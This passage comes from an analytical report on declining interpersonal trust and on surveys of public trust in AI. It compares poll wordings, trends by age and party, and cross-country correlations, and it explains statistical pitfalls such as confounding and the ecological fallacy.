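Trust has risen or stayed high in some countries. Silver and colleagues cite the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries the standard trust question since 1981. It found that trust rose by around ten points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. According to Kenworthy, trust has stayed very high in Denmark and Sweden, although Sweden took in many more immigrants than Denmark.

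The European Social Survey asks people to rate their trust in others from 0 ("can't be too careful") to 10 ("most people can be trusted"). Silver and colleagues report that many European publics have become more trusting on this measure too. The most recent changes are harder to interpret because the pandemic led the survey to replace interviews with self-completed questionnaires in eight countries between its ninth and tenth rounds. As the European Social Survey (2024) explains, a change in those countries could reflect the passage of time, a different mix of respondents, or people answering differently without an interviewer. The switch can't explain rises that began before the pandemic.

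In Latin America, by contrast, trust in other people has fallen. Keefer and Scartascini (2022), in the Inter-American Development Bank report *Trust*, put the share of people there who trust others at 22% in the early 1980s and 11% in the late 2010s. The early surveys covered only a few of the region's countries, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

The countries where trust rose are a useful check on the substitution hypothesis. Germans and Britons have also taken up chatbots, though they had no decline in trust to make up for.

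### What the question measures

The standard trust question leaves "most people" undefined. Someone who pictures her neighbours and colleagues reports something closer to particularized trust than someone who pictures a crowd at a railway station. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, found that the phrase brings to mind a wider circle of people in rich countries than in Confucian ones such as China. Two countries with the same score may therefore differ in how far people trust strangers.

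Landesvatter and Bauer (2025), in *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?*, asked Americans what they had been thinking of when they answered various trust questions, then trained software to sort the replies. Questions that mention "strangers" came closest to measuring trust in unknown people. Questions that describe a specific situation more often made people think of someone they knew, although researchers had hoped these questions would be more precise.

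In Marquette's 2026 survey, 54% of Americans said most people can be trusted, but only 34% trusted a stranger who strikes up a conversation with them, and 11% trusted one who knocks on their door. By contrast, 79% trusted the people they work with, and 72% trusted someone they recognised from the neighbourhood. At least some of the people who say they trust "most people" must not be counting strangers.

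In the same poll, the generation gap was wider for familiar people than for strangers. People born in the 2000s were 16 points less likely than those born before 1960 to trust a stranger who starts a conversation, but 23 points less likely to trust their co-workers and 34 points less likely to trust a familiar face from the neighbourhood. They trusted door-to-door and phone salespeople slightly more than the older group did. Because this is only one poll, the gaps could be due to age or generation. Even so, the office worker who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague might be part of the same change as the traveller.

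Small changes in wording can reverse the comparison between trust and fairness. The GSS also asks whether most people would try to be fair or would take advantage of you. In the two-option web version of 2022, 43% said fair, more than the 32% who said most people can be trusted. Marquette asks whether people would try to be fair "no matter what", and 41% say yes, fewer than the 54% who say most people can be trusted.

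Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, object to the question on broader grounds. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They argue that researchers have built one Western form of trust into their measures. In places where people rely on lasting relationships and mutual obligation, they will report little trust in unspecified others, even if they constantly depend on each other. This is close to Yamagishi's account of Japan.

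To test the idea, Lin and Gelfand combined five international datasets, three from surveys and two from experiments in which people played games for money. Trust tended to be higher in countries culturally closer to the United States, but the correlation was only 0.16. Trust correlated more strongly with the quality of a country's institutions and with individualism, at 0.37 for each.

These results don't establish bias. If honest courts make it safer to rely on strangers, an accurate measure would also find more trust where courts are honest, and Lin and Gelfand cite an experiment in which better institutions made people more trusting. The differences between the datasets are stronger evidence of bias. The correlation with institutional quality was 0.70 for the World Values Survey question, but 0.29 for how much players sent a stranger in a trust game and 0.14 for how much they contributed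 in a prisoner's dilemma. Part of the difference in survey trust between Sweden and a country with weak institutions may therefore reflect how people answer the question rather than how they treat strangers. However, the games covered fewer countries, and a laboratory game is an odd setting for trust.

The objection has less force for trends within one country than for comparisons between countries, including any that compare trust in people with trust in AI. If the question misses something about how Americans trust, it presumably missed it in 1972 as well.

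### Expected and actual honesty

A trust question measures what people expect of others, and those expectations can be wrong. The best-known test of these expectations is the experiment in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019). Research assistants in 40 countries took more than 17,000 wallets to the counters of banks, hotels, museums and other public places. They told an employee they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to deal with it, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case with the supposed owner's email address inside.

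Employees contacted the owner of about 40% of the wallets with no money and 51% of those holding the equivalent of about $13. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets holding about $94, and the rate rose to 72%. Members of the public whom they asked to guess the results had predicted that people would return fewer wallets as the sum grew.

The *World Happiness Report* (2025) compared actual returns like these with how often people in each country expected a lost wallet to be returned. The actual rate was about twice what they expected. The true gap may be smaller, because an employee at a reception desk, possibly watched by colleagues, is not quite the stranger people imagine finding their wallet. Still, the gap fits the earlier point that undue pessimism about strangers tends to go uncorrected.

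The wallet experiment wasn't run in 1972, so it can't show whether Americans have become less honest since then. Laboratory games offer a longer record. Kenworthy cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2022) of the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. Cooperation between American strangers in these games rose between the 1950s and the 2010s, while trust fell. Games for small stakes differ greatly from daily life, but this is some evidence that Americans' opinion of strangers has worsened without strangers behaving worse.

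### Proposed causes

In a review of possible causes, Kenworthy puts trust in government first. Trust in government fell sharply during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, and its correlation over time with trust in people is 0.85. The correlation for membership of civic associations, the cause Putnam favours, is nearly as high at 0.80.

But any two things that trend for decades will correlate. Kenworthy finds an even larger correlation, −0.93, between trust and the foreign-born share of the population, but rightly discounts it because trust was already falling fast in the 1960s and 1970s, when few residents were foreign-born. However, that early drop may be partly due to a change in the survey question, and the same drop is part of the case that Vietnam and Watergate lowered trust. Comparisons between rich countries offer firmer evidence for the role of trust in government, which has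 a correlation of 0.76 with trust in other people, compared with 0.36 for civic membership. But either kind of trust could influence the other, and Silver and colleagues say researchers haven't agreed on which comes first.

Other explanations fit less well. Violent crime has dropped steeply since the early 1990s without any recovery in trust. More Americans go to college than before, which should have raised trust if anything. Income inequality grew as trust fell, but between 1980 and 2000 trust didn't tend to fall more in the states where inequality grew more.

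Social media does not seem to explain the decline in trust. In Marquette's 2026 polls, 59% of people who used at most one platform were trusting, compared with 46% of those who used five or more. But heavy users are mostly young, and among people born in the 2000s, 34% of each group were trusting. Most of the decline had also happened by the early 2000s, before Facebook existed.

The generational pattern narrows the possible causes. A shock such as a scandal or a recession should affect people of all ages at about the same time. A decline in which each generation starts out warier than the last points to a change in how people grow up that went on for decades. Marquette's pollster, Charles Franklin, suggested to the Badger Institute that the decline may be linked to the long fall in trust in government that began with the unrest of the 1960s. Less time spent with other people and growing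 hostility between the political parties would also fit the pattern. Silver and colleagues discuss both but say they can't show that either caused the decline.

Americans' trust in other people had already fallen by at least twelve percentage points when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI chatbots came too late to have caused that decline. Marquette found that 55% of Americans trusted other people that year and 54% did in 2026.

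## What surveys of trust in AI measure and find

Pollsters have no standard question about trust in AI. Each has written its own, mostly since ChatGPT appeared. Results for the United States range from 5% who trust AI "a lot" to 62% who trust it to give honest information, mainly because the questions differ.

### How the question shapes the figure

The 5% figure comes from a YouGov online poll that asked 1,287 American adults in December 2025 about their trust in AI's recommendations and information. Another 26% said they trusted AI "somewhat", 23% were neutral and 41% expressed distrust. Combining the two groups that expressed trust would give a figure of 31%.

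Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 adults in March 2026 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and asked how much of the time they could trust the information AI generates. Quinnipiac's figure of 21% combines the 3% who said almost all of the time and the 18% who said most of the time. Another 49% said "only some of the time", so 70% trust AI's information at least sometimes.

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports a July and August 2026 survey of 1,036 adults, conducted with funding from the non-profit USAFacts. Of those surveyed, 9% were extremely or very confident that information from chatbots or AI search results is "reliable and factual", 41% were somewhat confident, and 49% were not very or not at all confident.

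Other pollsters ask about trust in companies. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a series with Bentley University, found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Gallup's figure includes people who answered "some". Counted the same way, Pew's figure is 33%.

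| Survey | What people judged | Strong answers only | Middle answer included |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | AI's recommendations and information | 5% | 31% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Information AI generates | 21% | 70% |
| AP-NORC, summer 2026 | Whether AI's information is reliable and factual | 9% | 50% |
| AP-NORC, summer 2026 | Chatbots' information about the government | 7% | 29% |
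| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Companies developing and using AI | 8% | 33% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Businesses using AI | n/a | 27% |
| YouGov, December 2025 | AI making decisions or taking actions | n/a | 18% |

Counting the middle answer as trust at least triples every figure that allows the comparison. It is hard to say whether it should count. A traveller who relies on a chatbot for directions but not for medical advice could truthfully say that she trusts it only some of the time. Her trust may be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the chatbot is, in which case trusting it more would be a mistake.

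The 62% comes from a survey sponsored by TD Bank, in which 90% trusted family and friends to give honest information. The survey deserves less weight than an independent poll because banks benefit when customers accept automated services. The word "honest" probably raises the figure too. Someone who thinks chatbots often make mistakes but have no reason to lie could call them honest and still tell AP-NORC that she has little confidence in their facts.

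Answers vary with what people are asked to judge, even within one survey. In AP-NORC's survey, 16% of respondents said chatbots' results are always or often factual, but 7% said they trust chatbots a great deal or quite a bit on the subject of government. Fifteen percent said they trusted AI-powered search results that much on the outcome of the midterm elections. The equivalent figure in 2024 was 7%, but that question was about chatbots, so the new wording may explain some of the rise. AP-NORC described the rise in its press release as growth in the use of AI search, although the full results show that the question was about trust.

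Question wording can affect results even when surveys ask about trust in the same thing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, includes two surveys from spring 2025 that asked Americans whether they trusted their government to regulate AI. Ipsos, a polling company, found that 31% trusted it to do so responsibly, and Pew found that 44% trusted it to do so effectively. In February 2026, Pew instead asked how much confidence people had that the government would regulate AI effectively. It found that 5% had a great deal or quite a bit, and another 20% had some. Opinion may have worsened between the two Pew surveys, but that is very unlikely to explain the whole difference between 44% and 5%.

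These surveys are therefore poor evidence of how many Americans trust AI. They are better evidence of change over time, when a pollster repeats a question, and of differences between groups that answered the same question.

### Use has grown faster than trust

Many more Americans are using AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of 5,154 adults surveyed online in July 2026 had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Pew found that 33% of Americans in August 2024 had ever used a chatbot, and that 49% in February 2026 said they "ever use" one. The newer wording leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and stopped, so the real increase was probably larger.

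Trust in AI did not rise along with its use. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) includes trend data showing that 22% of respondents trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time in April 2025 and 21% did in March 2026, while the share using AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%. In Rutgers's surveys, confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed, remaining at 46%. Pew's figures for confidence in AI companies were the same in 2026 as in 2024, with 8% at the top of the scale and 59% answering "not too much" or "none".

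YouGov called trust in AI "low and declining". When it asked people how their trust had changed over the past year, 25% said it had decreased and 21% said it had increased. The difference is small, and people's memories of how much they used to trust AI are less reliable than answers collected at the time.

In AP-NORC's surveys, the share of Americans with little or no confidence that AI's information is reliable and factual fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, far more than sampling error could explain. The share who were extremely or very confident rose from 5% to 9%. On information about the government, the share who trusted chatbots only a little or not at all fell from 81% to 71%. Outright distrust of what chatbots say has therefore receded in one good series, though firm trust is still rare, so it is too simple to say that American trust in AI has stalled.

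The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results can both be right. Most of the change in AP-NORC's results was from low confidence to "somewhat confident", and Quinnipiac's series covers a shorter period. Quinnipiac's scale could also miss a shift from thinking chatbots are usually wrong to thinking they are usually worth consulting, since people with either view might answer "only some of the time".

Opinion of AI's effects has clearly worsened. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in eleven months. Gallup found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good in general, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as in 2023. Trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 31% to 27% over the same year but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

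People can use AI more without trusting it more if the stakes are low or they have little choice. Of the chatbot users Pew surveyed, 86% use chatbots to search for information, where a wrong answer may waste only a few minutes. In a Rutgers survey, nearly a third of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. Distrust still keeps some people from using chatbots. Of the adults who don't use them, 45% gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason, though more cited lack of interest (60%) or worries about their personal information (54%).

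Experience with AI doesn't seem to teach people much about the technology. Rutgers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for all respondents, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. Guessing at random between two answers would score 50% on average. Daily users may still have learned which AI answers to rely on, since that doesn't require knowing how the technology works.

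### A reversal between the parties

In Rutgers' survey, overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed flat between late 2024 and summer 2026, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

Trust in government shifted in a similar way after a Republican replaced a Democrat as president in January 2025. AP-NORC found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. According to Good Morning America, Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%.

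This is what the stewardship hypothesis predicts, since people's confidence in AI moved with their trust in the institutions that oversee it. It's hard to explain as substitution, which predicts that Democrats would turn to AI as they lost faith in the government. But supporters of a party may copy its leaders' enthusiasm for a technology without thinking about regulators. The pattern also may not last. Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop in any political group, though they remained the most trusting.

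### Why the young cooled most

Young adults' opinion of AI worsened more than any other age group's in 2026. Gallup found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024. The share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

Pew's series is longer, but it measures concern and not trust. The question in Pew Research Center (2026) is whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report the results for 3,488 adults in June 2026. Overall, 52% were more concerned than excited, the same as in 2023. The age groups had moved in different directions:

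| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% |

Concern rose by 16 points in two years among people under 30 and fell by nine among those aged 50 to 64. The figures for each age group are less precise than the national figure because they come from only part of the sample, but a 16-point change is too large to dismiss.

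Young people trust information from AI more than older people do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 26% of people born from 1997 onwards trusted it most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of those born from 1946 to 1964 and 6% of those born before 1946. YouGov found that 33% of the youngest generation said their trust had grown over the past year, compared with 14% of baby boomers. Young people also use AI the most, and 51% use it at least weekly.

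Worry about jobs may explain how adults under 30 can trust AI more and like it less. In Pew's survey, 73% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Someone who fears that AI will take her job must think it can do the work, or at least that employers will think it can. Each improvement in the chatbot then gives her reason both to rely on it more and to worry more. A poll with questions only about concern would not show that trust can rise too.

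Young people also trust other people the least, as the Marquette poll showed, so the age pattern appears to fit the substitution hypothesis. But greater familiarity with chatbots among them would produce the same pattern.

### Rich and emerging economies

The largest international survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a firm that sells advice on adopting AI. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it.

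Gillespie and colleagues found that 53% of employees trusted AI for use at work. They measured trust by asking whether people rely on AI's output to inform decisions and whether they are comfortable sharing the information that AI tools need. These questions fit the definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable better than most do, since a person could come to regret either relying on AI or sharing information with it. But they also make trust harder to separate from reliance, so it is less surprising that reported trust is highest in the countries that use AI most.

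In India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, more than 80% of employees said they regularly used AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half reported regular use, and 40% to 48% trusted AI.

The survey was online, which casts doubt on how much of this difference is real. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. Suppose a quarter of workers in some country resemble the people in an online panel, and 80% of them trust AI at work, while only 40% of other workers do. A survey of the panel would give 80%, but the figure for all workers would be 50% (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40), little higher than in Europe.

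Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries held after they controlled for age and education. These controls reduce the bias from using online panels but can't remove it, because a 30-year-old graduate in Lagos who fills in online surveys probably uses AI more than one who doesn't. Stanford HAI also points out that data covering whole populations show AI adoption rising with national income, the reverse of the pattern in the workplace survey. This suggests that online panels overstate AI use in poorer countries, and perhaps trust as well.

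An Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025 found a similar contrast, with people in Southeast Asia among the most optimistic about AI and people in North America and Europe the least. People in the more optimistic countries also tended to trust their governments to regulate AI responsibly. In Singapore 81% did, and in Indonesia 76%, compared with 31% in the United States. Like the difference between the American parties, this pattern fits the stewardship hypothesis. But it could also arise if people in some countries agree more readily with survey statements in general, which would raise their scores on both questions.

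Attitudes toward AI have improved in some countries even as they cooled in the United States. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. Across all the countries Ipsos surveyed, that share rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous rose from 50% to 52%.

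### AI compared with people and institutions

Few surveys ask about AI and other people in the same terms, but Ipsos does so on fairness. In 2024, 54% of its respondents trusted AI not to discriminate against any group of people, while 45% trusted people not to. In 2025, both figures were 55%. The true gap is uncertain, because a ten-point rise in trust in people in a single year is suspiciously large and the countries in the survey change from year to year. Still, about as many respondents trust AI to be fair as trust other people to be, and fairness is one of the few respects in which survey respondents rate AI as highly as people or higher.

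AP-NORC asked Americans how much they trusted 15 sources for information about the government. Chatbots came last, with 7% trusting them a great deal or quite a bit, compared with 9% for businesses, 11% for federal agencies, and 12% for social media. Public television and radio came first, with only 27%. Many people trust no one on this subject, and chatbots might have ranked higher for recipes or spreadsheets.

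AP-NORC also asked what would make people likely to consider information factual. Nine percent said they would be extremely or very likely to do so if an AI bot or agent had verified it, compared with 12% if their friends and family thought it was true and 49% if scientists had verified it. The three-point gap between AI and friends and family could be due to chance. But 66% said they would be unlikely to consider information factual if AI had verified it, compared with 44% if friends and family thought it was true.

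The 12% for friends and family doesn't conflict with the 90% in the TD Bank survey, because the two questions measure different kinds of trust. In Mayer's terms, one is about integrity and the other mostly about ability. A woman may be sure that her brother would never lie to her and still not take his word on tax law. Whether AI comes close to friends and family or trails far behind them therefore depends on which kind of trust a pollster asks about. People who start consulting a chatbot instead of a relative about their taxes may still consider the relative just as honest.

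Few people go to AI first when they want to check something. For news about the midterm elections, 4% said they would start with a chatbot, 5% with a friend or relative and 37% with an internet search. In 2024, almost nobody named a chatbot. But search engines now show AI summaries at the top of their results, and 60% of Americans told Pew that they read them, so some of the 37% are probably checking the news with AI too.

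Gallup asks Americans whether AI does specific tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. Since 2023, the share answering "worse" has fallen by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice, mostly because more Americans now answer "about as well". The share answering "better" grew only for help with homework, from 26% to 29%. Americans still thought AI did worse than people at every task that Gallup had asked about in both years.

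### The companies behind AI

Quinnipiac's poll suggests that many people who trust AI's answers don't think well of the companies that supply them. This would count against Goldberg's claim that trusting a device means trusting its maker.

Asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent their interests, 5% of respondents said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 25% trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But 64% of the group who said they knew a great deal also said AI's leaders did not represent their interests, and only 9% said they did.

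The share of people who said AI's leaders don't represent them rose ten points from April 2025, while the share with no opinion fell eight. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people forming an opinion rather than from disappointed supporters, who were very few to begin with.

Other polls also found distrust of AI companies. A CNN poll in June 2026, reported by Good Morning America, found that 69% of Americans had little or no trust in AI developers to put their users' interests first. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain said they weren't fans of the AI giants. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, from August 2026, describes a survey in which young people were wary of leading figures in AI, and nearly half expected AI to harm their careers.

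People who mistrust the makers but use the product may be treating it the way the customers in Baier's poisoned shop treated the food. They might also be relying on assurance, if they think that a company with doubtful motives still has a strong incentive to make its chatbot accurate. That incentive doesn't protect privacy, because a company can profit from what users tell it even when its answers are right. In Pew's survey, 71% thought that AI would make their personal information less secure.

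### What people refuse to hand over

Americans trust AI to act much less than they trust it to inform them. A separate YouGov poll in December 2025 asked 1,187 adults about their trust in AI systems to "go beyond providing information and make decisions and/or take actions". Of those surveyed, 18% trusted AI at least somewhat to do this, and 53% did not trust it. Among the youngest generation, 26% trusted it and 43% did not.

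When YouGov listed tasks and asked which ones people would not trust AI with even in principle, 68% chose acting on their behalf without their reviewing each action, and 63% chose making political decisions. More than a third would not trust it with planning travel or officiating at sports. Ten percent ruled out none of the tasks.

Respondents most firmly reject AI when it would have power over them. Quinnipiac found that 80% would be unwilling to have a job where an AI program directly supervised them, assigned their tasks and set their schedule, while 15% would be willing. The youngest generation was similarly unwilling, at 82%. Rutgers asked about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each one, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% said it shouldn't be used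 at all. More people would accept AI as an assistant, at least in some cases, with 34% allowing it to assist with hiring and 26% with parole.

Some of these refusals have little to do with accuracy. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81% wanted both to read their scans, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of low trust in AI. Wanting both is weak evidence of that, because two readers may catch different mistakes and a patient loses nothing by asking for a second opinion. The preference for the human alone over the AI alone is stronger evidence, because Quinnipiac had asked people to assume that the human was less accurate. Those who chose only the human may not have accepted that assumption, or they may want someone who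 can explain the result and answer for a mistake.

Unlike with a scan, no later test shows whether a parole decision was correct. A prisoner can accept an unwelcome decision more easily if someone has listened to her case and can be held accountable for the outcome. A person could therefore think AI is highly accurate and still refuse to let it decide. That refusal would not be evidence against the substitution hypothesis for information, but it would limit how far substitution could go.

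People may also do things with AI that they tell pollsters they would refuse to do. Gillespie and colleagues' survey found that 66% had relied on AI's output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. That survey covered 47 countries, while YouGov's 68% were Americans imagining an AI agent, so the two groups may barely overlap. But approving each action takes time, and some people who insist on it may start to approve actions they haven't read.

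## Surveys that compare trust in people with trust in AI

To find out whether people who distrust others trust AI more, researchers have to ask the same respondents about both. Few surveys include both questions, and some researchers have instead compared national averages from two separate surveys, country by country.

### A correlation across 38 countries

The most direct support for the substitution hypothesis comes from *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026). It uses World Values Survey data on trust in other people and data on trust in AI from the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues (full report: University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI*, 2025). In a matched sample of 38 countries, the two measures had a correlation of −0.346.

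A correlation of −1 would mean that trust in AI rises in exact step as trust in people falls, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring −0.346 gives 0.12, so the two kinds of trust share about 12% of their variation. The p-value of 0.033 means that if the two were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in thirty. With only 38 countries, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.60 to −0.03, so the relationship could be strong or almost absent.

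The result probably isn't due to a few unusual countries. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the countries' rank order, was slightly stronger at −0.406 (p = 0.011). A Theil-Sen regression, which takes the median of the slopes between every pair of countries, also gave a negative slope. The study concludes that where people have little trust in each other, AI can compensate for humans and institutions that seem untrustworthy.

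The Nordic countries show that the pattern is loose. People there all report high trust in others, but the share willing to trust AI was 25% in Finland, 36% in Sweden, 41% in Denmark and 54% in Norway. Finland ranked last of the 47 countries and Norway tenth. Because trust in other people is high in all of these countries, it can't explain such a large difference.

### Income, democracy and online panels

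People in rich countries tend to report more trust in other people and less trust in AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Wealth could therefore produce the correlation between distrust of people and trust in AI, even if distrusting people doesn't lead anyone to trust AI. Someone who trusts doctors may still ask a chatbot about a rash because the nearest doctor is a day's journey away.

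*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) shows how much a correlation of this kind can shrink. It uses the same data on AI from 47 countries but compares trust in AI with how democratic each country is, on an index from 0 to 10. Democracy alone accounted for 47% of the variation in trust in AI, about four times the share in the 38-country study. Each extra point on the index was associated with 0.18 points less trust on a seven-point scale. With controls for GDP per capita, age, sex, education and AI literacy, the difference fell to 0.04 points and was no longer statistically significant.

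Democracy may still make a difference. With eleven predictors and 47 countries, the estimate is too imprecise to rule this out, and more democratic countries still had lower acceptance of AI after the same controls. Controlling for AI literacy is also questionable, because people who already trust AI are more likely to learn to use it.

A short calculation shows how strong a third factor would have to be to explain away the 38-country result. Let r be the correlation of −0.346, let a be the third factor's correlation with trust in people, and let b be its correlation with trust in AI. The correlation that remains when the factor is held constant is

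(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The remaining correlation is zero when ab equals r. For democracy, b is about −0.69 (the negative square root of 0.47), so an a of 0.50 would remove the whole correlation. Lin and Gelfand found a correlation of 0.70 between answers to the World Values Survey's trust question and the quality of a country's institutions. Institutional quality isn't the same as democracy, and the set of countries differs, so using 0.70 for a gives only a rough estimate. With that value, the remaining correlation would be +0.26, meaning that among countries with similar institutions, those with more trust in people would tend to trust AI more.

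Controlling for income is reasonable, but the case for controlling for institutions is weaker. If corrupt courts make people distrust each other, and that distrust makes them turn to AI, then controlling for the courts' influence also removes some of the effect the researchers are looking for. No set of controls is likely to settle this with data from 38 countries.

Kiss and Rosa-García also suggest explanations for their result that don't involve substitution. People used to officials who never explain their decisions may object less to a machine that doesn't either. People brought up to defer to authority may extend that deference to AI. In both cases, people in undemocratic countries would have high trust in AI because they accept the people in charge, not because they distrust them.

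Another weakness of the 38-country comparison is that its data on trust in people and its data on trust in AI came from different respondents. The World Values Survey mostly samples whole populations, whereas the AI survey used online panels, which may overstate trust in AI in poorer countries. The educated city-dwellers on those panels may also trust strangers more than their compatriots do, but the comparison assigns them their country's average level of trust in strangers.

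According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 17.8% of Romanians aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months in 2025, the lowest share in the EU. Denmark had the highest, at 48.4%. Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) point out in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* that the online survey reversed the order, with 62% of Romanians and 57% of Danes using AI at least every few months. That question covered AI more broadly, which may explain part of the reversal. Differences in education between the panels may also have contributed. In the Romanian panel, 56% had a degree, compared with 45% in the Danish panel, and Eurostat found that Romanians aged 25 to 64 with higher education were about sixteen times as likely to use generative AI as those with the least education.

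The latest World Values Survey data give some reason to doubt that poorer countries are much keener on AI. Flanders and Nungsari sorted their 24 countries into three groups by their people's values. Among people with an opinion, 66% in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco thought AI was good for humanity, compared with 61% in a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, Japan and Sweden, and 57% in a group that includes Nigeria, Kenya, Pakistan and Peru. The largest gap between these groups is about half the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies in the online survey, and the differences don't follow income.

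However, the question was different, and these shares leave out the many people in some countries who had not heard of AI. *Understanding Trust in AI as an Information Source* (Hazra and Serra-Garcia, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 2,900 people in 11 countries. It measured how much they trusted answers to policy questions from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Here too, trust was significantly lower in high-income countries, especially among people with right-leaning views or less education. The gap between rich and poor countries is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

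Optimism about technology doesn't explain much of it. In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, between 74% and 82% of people in emerging economies felt optimistic or excited about AI, and 56% felt worried. In advanced economies, people were about as likely to feel worried as optimistic. But optimism about AI is too close to trust in AI to be much of an explanation. A broader belief in science would be a better one, but it doesn't fit what Flanders and Nungsari found. Of the three groups they compared, the one that thought best of AI was the least convinced that science and technology make the world better.

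### Why countries can mislead about people

Even if the correlation held after every control, it would not show that distrustful people trust AI more. Suppose that in country A, 60% of people trust others, and 45% of them trust AI, compared with 35% of the rest. In country B, only 20% trust others, and 70% of them trust AI, compared with 60% of the rest. Overall trust in AI is then higher in country B (62% versus 41%), even though people who trust others are more likely to trust AI in both countries.

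| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust others | 60% | 20% |
| Trust AI, among those who trust others | 45% | 70% |
| Trust AI, among those who don't | 35% | 60% |
| Trust AI, whole country | 41% | 62% |

The national figures are weighted averages: 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 35 = 41 for country A, and 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 62 for country B. In both countries, people who trust others are ten percentage points more likely to trust AI, as the common-disposition hypothesis predicts. Yet the country with less trust in people has more trust in AI, as the substitution hypothesis predicts. Inferring individual behaviour from national averages is called the ecological fallacy.

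This mistake would distort forecasts of what happens as trust declines. If trust in others fell in country A from 60% to 20%, and the people who lost trust became like the distrustful people already there, trust in AI would fall to 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 35, or 37%. A forecaster who used the comparison with country B would instead expect trust in AI to rise by 21 points. But a decline in trust would not by itself give country A the conditions that make people in country B keener on AI, such as a shortage of doctors.

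Individual answers can also mislead if researchers pool them without regard to country. A pooled sample of 100 people from each country would include 80 who trust others, of whom 41 (51%) trust AI, and 120 who don't, of whom 62 (52%) trust AI. The ten-point gap within each country disappears because most of the people who trust others come from the country where trust in AI is lower. A survey of many countries therefore needs to compare people with others in the same country.

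### Do trusting people think better of AI?

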